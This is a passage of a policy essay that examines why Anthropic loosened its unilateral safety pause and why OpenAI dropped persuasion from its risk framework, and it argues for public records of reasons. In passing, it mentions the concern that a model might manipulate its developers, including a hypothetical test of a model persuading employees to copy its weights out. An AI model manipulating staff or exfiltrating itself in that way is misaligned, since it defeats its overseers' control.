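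Other testimony supports the opposite reading. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, wrote in the same discussion that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Zvi quotes an older exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". In 2026 Hubinger replied that he had been defending the conditions as clear, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time.

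Hubinger's distinction is useful even though it came late. The evidence from 2023 fairly strongly suggests that the promise applied even if ordinary competitors kept going. But Version 1.0 plainly allowed the board to amend the policy, without limiting what the board could remove. The record does not show what reason the board would have considered good enough to remove the pause. The only substantial loosening Anthropic had described in 2023 was for an emergency, but in 2026 it loosened the policy substantially to prepare for a situation that, by its own account, "has not yet arisen".

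#### The reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic officially cited a collective action problem, in which overall risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

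Karnofsky placed the emphasis elsewhere, describing the change mainly as a fix for design flaws. He did not think a recent discovery about regulation had prompted it. He thought Anthropic's models might, within about two years, reach the thresholds that seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. In his view, the company could not achieve that protection in time without pausing for perhaps years or slowing down almost as much. Since crossing those thresholds would trigger a costly pause, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models had not crossed them. He did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls.

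Karnofsky also thought the original idea had assumed too clear a line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that pausing while the evidence was this unclear would look like raising a false alarm.

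These reasons are compatible, but they have different implications for the 2023 promise. If competition was the main problem, the drafters had already considered it and refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse for their own. If the goals were unachievable, the drafters may not have known that when they made the promise.

#### What a docket would have added

If Anthropic had adopted Version 1.0 through rulemaking, someone would almost certainly have submitted a comment asking what would happen if rivals rushed ahead, since ARC Evals devoted a section of its page to that problem. The docket would probably have contained a draft, the comment and Anthropic's answer, which would probably have settled whether the promise covered a unilateral pause.

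Commenters might also have asked whether the required security was achievable, and a docket might have shown whether Anthropic had checked. Karnofsky recalls assuming in 2023 that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on anything unrealistic.

It probably would not have included Amodei's early drafts, because agencies mostly keep their internal deliberations out of the docket. It also would not have stopped Anthropic from repealing the promise, because agencies can revoke their own rules if they give adequate reasons. In *State Farm*, an agency had revoked a car safety requirement without giving adequate reasons. Anthropic did give reasons for its change in 2026, but a court reviewing an agency might still have asked why the agency no longer accepted the argument in the footnote.

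### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI left a better record on persuasion, because it explained in its policy why it included the category and, later, why it dropped it. OpenAI named persuasion as one of the risks it intended to track in its October 2023 reply to the UK government. Two months later, persuasion was one of the four tracked categories in the beta. OpenAI removed it in Version 2, in April 2025.

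#### Why OpenAI included persuasion

In the beta, OpenAI explained that strong persuasion is rare because it usually takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI defined the four risk levels by comparing a model's output with what people can do, and gave a reason for each.

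| Level in the beta | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reason in 2023 | Closest answer in Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | None needed |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed | Similar to hiring a large, cheap workforce for campaigns or scams | Rules against political manipulation, and investigations of misuse |
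| High | Like someone who can bring about change across a country | Could dramatically affect elections | The same measures, plus work on tracing the origin of AI content |
| Critical | Can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | None specific to this level |

OpenAI evidently included persuasion because it was worried about models manipulating their own developers, as well as about propaganda. It described its risk categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it included tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. One of its made-up examples of test results concerned whether a model could convince employees to copy its weights to a new location.

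OpenAI also used persuasion for one of the beta's two worked examples. In it, a newly trained model reaches "high" risk, so the company holds back deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium". It also secures the model against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups, and an outside auditor confirms the result. Around that time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

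#### Why OpenAI removed it

In Version 2, OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph. It said it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and would keep studying persuasion and investigating misuse. It believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as the standards and state laws it supported on the provenance of AI content. It also wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

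OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Persuasion may have failed the severity criterion, which Version 2 defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Manipulating an election might not directly cause either. But the beta defined catastrophic risk similarly, so OpenAI could have excluded persuasion for the same reason in 2023.

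The problem may instead have been the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. That argument is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, which usually takes time to work and which others can counter. It is much less convincing for a model that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything, because the people who would have to repair the harm might have been persuaded too.

The 2025 reasons only partly address the 2023 reasons. Usage rules and investigations are a sensible response to people who use a model for scams or political campaigns, and one developer's capability threshold may do little to limit society-wide propaganda. But OpenAI never explained why it no longer needed to watch for the "critical" level. A ban on political manipulation by users also does little to stop a model from manipulating OpenAI's employees.

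OpenAI did keep some of this second concern. Version 2 mentions social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy" and deception under "Undermining Safeguards". OpenAI studies both of these research categories but sets no "High" or "Critical" thresholds for them. The paragraph on persuasion does not mention the move, so a reader has to find it by comparing the two texts.

The five criteria were new, and OpenAI had taken them partly from Meta's policy. OpenAI could therefore remove persuasion by applying a test that had not existed when it gave its original reasons, without having to find a mistake in them.

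#### What a docket would have added

A docket for Version 2 would probably have contained a proposal to remove the persuasion category, OpenAI's evidence on how persuasive its models were, comments, and a reply. Commenters would very likely have quoted OpenAI's own explanation of the "critical" level. OpenAI would then have had to name the criterion that persuasion failed and apply it to that level, which would have established its official reason for the removal. The docket might still not have shown whether other motives mattered, such as a wish to release models faster.

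OpenAI may already have much of this material. If its staff followed the beta's procedure for amendments, someone wrote down the evidence for keeping persuasion in the policy.

### Whose intent counts

When people at a company disagree about what a provision meant, the understanding of the body with authority to adopt it should usually count most. Anthropic required its board to approve updates to Version 1.0 after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei described as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. He also called the policy "a formal directive of its board". The *Chenery* principle similarly gives priority to the reasons of the agency that acted.

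Neither Anthropic's board nor the trust appears to have published its reasons for adopting the pause, and the directors may not even have agreed on what it meant. A reader can still use what the company's leaders said at the time to judge what a director would reasonably have taken the text to mean in September 2023. For that purpose, Amodei's Bletchley remarks matter more than anything he might say now. But they were a short speech to an audience he wanted to impress, and they cannot override the document.

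A drafter's private intention matters less than what the board considered. If Amodei had wanted an exception for rivals but never put it to the board, it would not have been part of the promise. But if the board had seen the exception in a draft and removed it, that would be strong evidence that the pause was meant to be unilateral.

Outside advisers' intentions matter mainly where the company adopted their proposals. ARC Evals' passage on rivals is therefore weak evidence about Version 1.0, which contained a narrower exception, but better evidence about where the clause in Version 2 came from.

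Under OpenAI's beta, the chief executive made the final decisions unless the board stepped in, so Altman's views on persuasion are more relevant than those of most employees. But his remark was a prediction about AI and did not explain any provision. The reasons printed in the beta are better evidence of intent, because OpenAI published them as part of the policy and attached each to a particular level.

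Statements by individual staff carry less weight because staff could not adopt the policy and may not have known why the board did. They may also have had a motive to overstate how firm its promises were, to justify working at an AI company, or how flexible they were, to justify a revision. Habryka's account is also weaker because outsiders cannot check private conversations with people he does not name. He said that some of these people had helped draft the policy, so their statements would be more valuable if they confirmed making them.

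Staff statements are better evidence of what the company let people believe. Zvi argues that Anthropic benefited when its employees presented the policy as a firm commitment, and that people relied on it. Karnofsky acknowledged the misleading impression in his post, but wrote in the discussion that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions based on those promises. If Anthropic encouraged people to rely on a unilateral promise, it may owe them something even if its board privately understood the promise differently.

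### Objections to using drafting history

#### People can quote it selectively

Someone accusing Anthropic of breaking its word can quote the sentence on pausing and leave out the board's power to amend the policy, while a defender can quote ARC Evals on rivals without mentioning that Anthropic wrote a narrower exception. American lawyers complain that people quote records of congressional debates just as selectively when interpreting laws.

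The best reply is that a fuller record makes selective quotation easier to expose. Readers can also set rules for weighing the evidence before they know which side it favors. For example, they can give adopted text more weight than speeches, and statements from the time more weight than later ones. These rules don't always help the same side, since they count against both Karnofsky's account of Version 1.0 and Habryka's recollections.

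#### Only the published text binds

According to this objection, a company has promised only what it published, so its drafts and its executives' hopes are irrelevant. This is mostly right about clear provisions. Karnofsky's statement that a voluntary pause was not a core goal cannot add an exception to a sentence that lacks one. Similarly, the beta's reasons for tracking persuasion do not oblige OpenAI to keep tracking it after adopting a new policy.

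But the text leaves some questions open. Version 1.0 had both a firm promise to pause and an open-ended power to amend, and readers have to work out how the two fit together. The drafting history also helps readers judge a change, even when nobody disputes what either version means. Version 2 shows that OpenAI dropped persuasion, but a reader needs to know why it was included to decide whether OpenAI had good reason to drop it.

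#### Private promises are not public rules

Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety policies voluntarily, and critics who treat each revision as a betrayal may discourage companies from promising anything ambitious. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first design if he had shared his critics' view of revisions. He wanted people to judge changes on their merits rather than presume they are bad. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a vague policy that a company never has to weaken could be worse than an ambitious one that it later revises.

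However, people can't judge a change on its merits without knowing what the old provision was for, and a company can explain that without adopting the rest of the rulemaking procedure. Such an explanation could also have protected Anthropic. If the company had written in 2023 that it would reconsider the pause unless other developers made a similar promise, its critics would have had a much weaker case in 2026.

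The promises are also becoming less of a private matter. GovAI notes that these policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If California sought a fine under SB 53, a court might have to decide what an unclear provision requires, and both sides would have reason to look for evidence of what the company meant by it.

These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to follow their policies, and argued that Anthropic was the first to change its policy so that following it no longer bound the company to such commitments. If a company's legal duty depends on what it writes in its policy, the public has a stronger claim to know why the company changed it.
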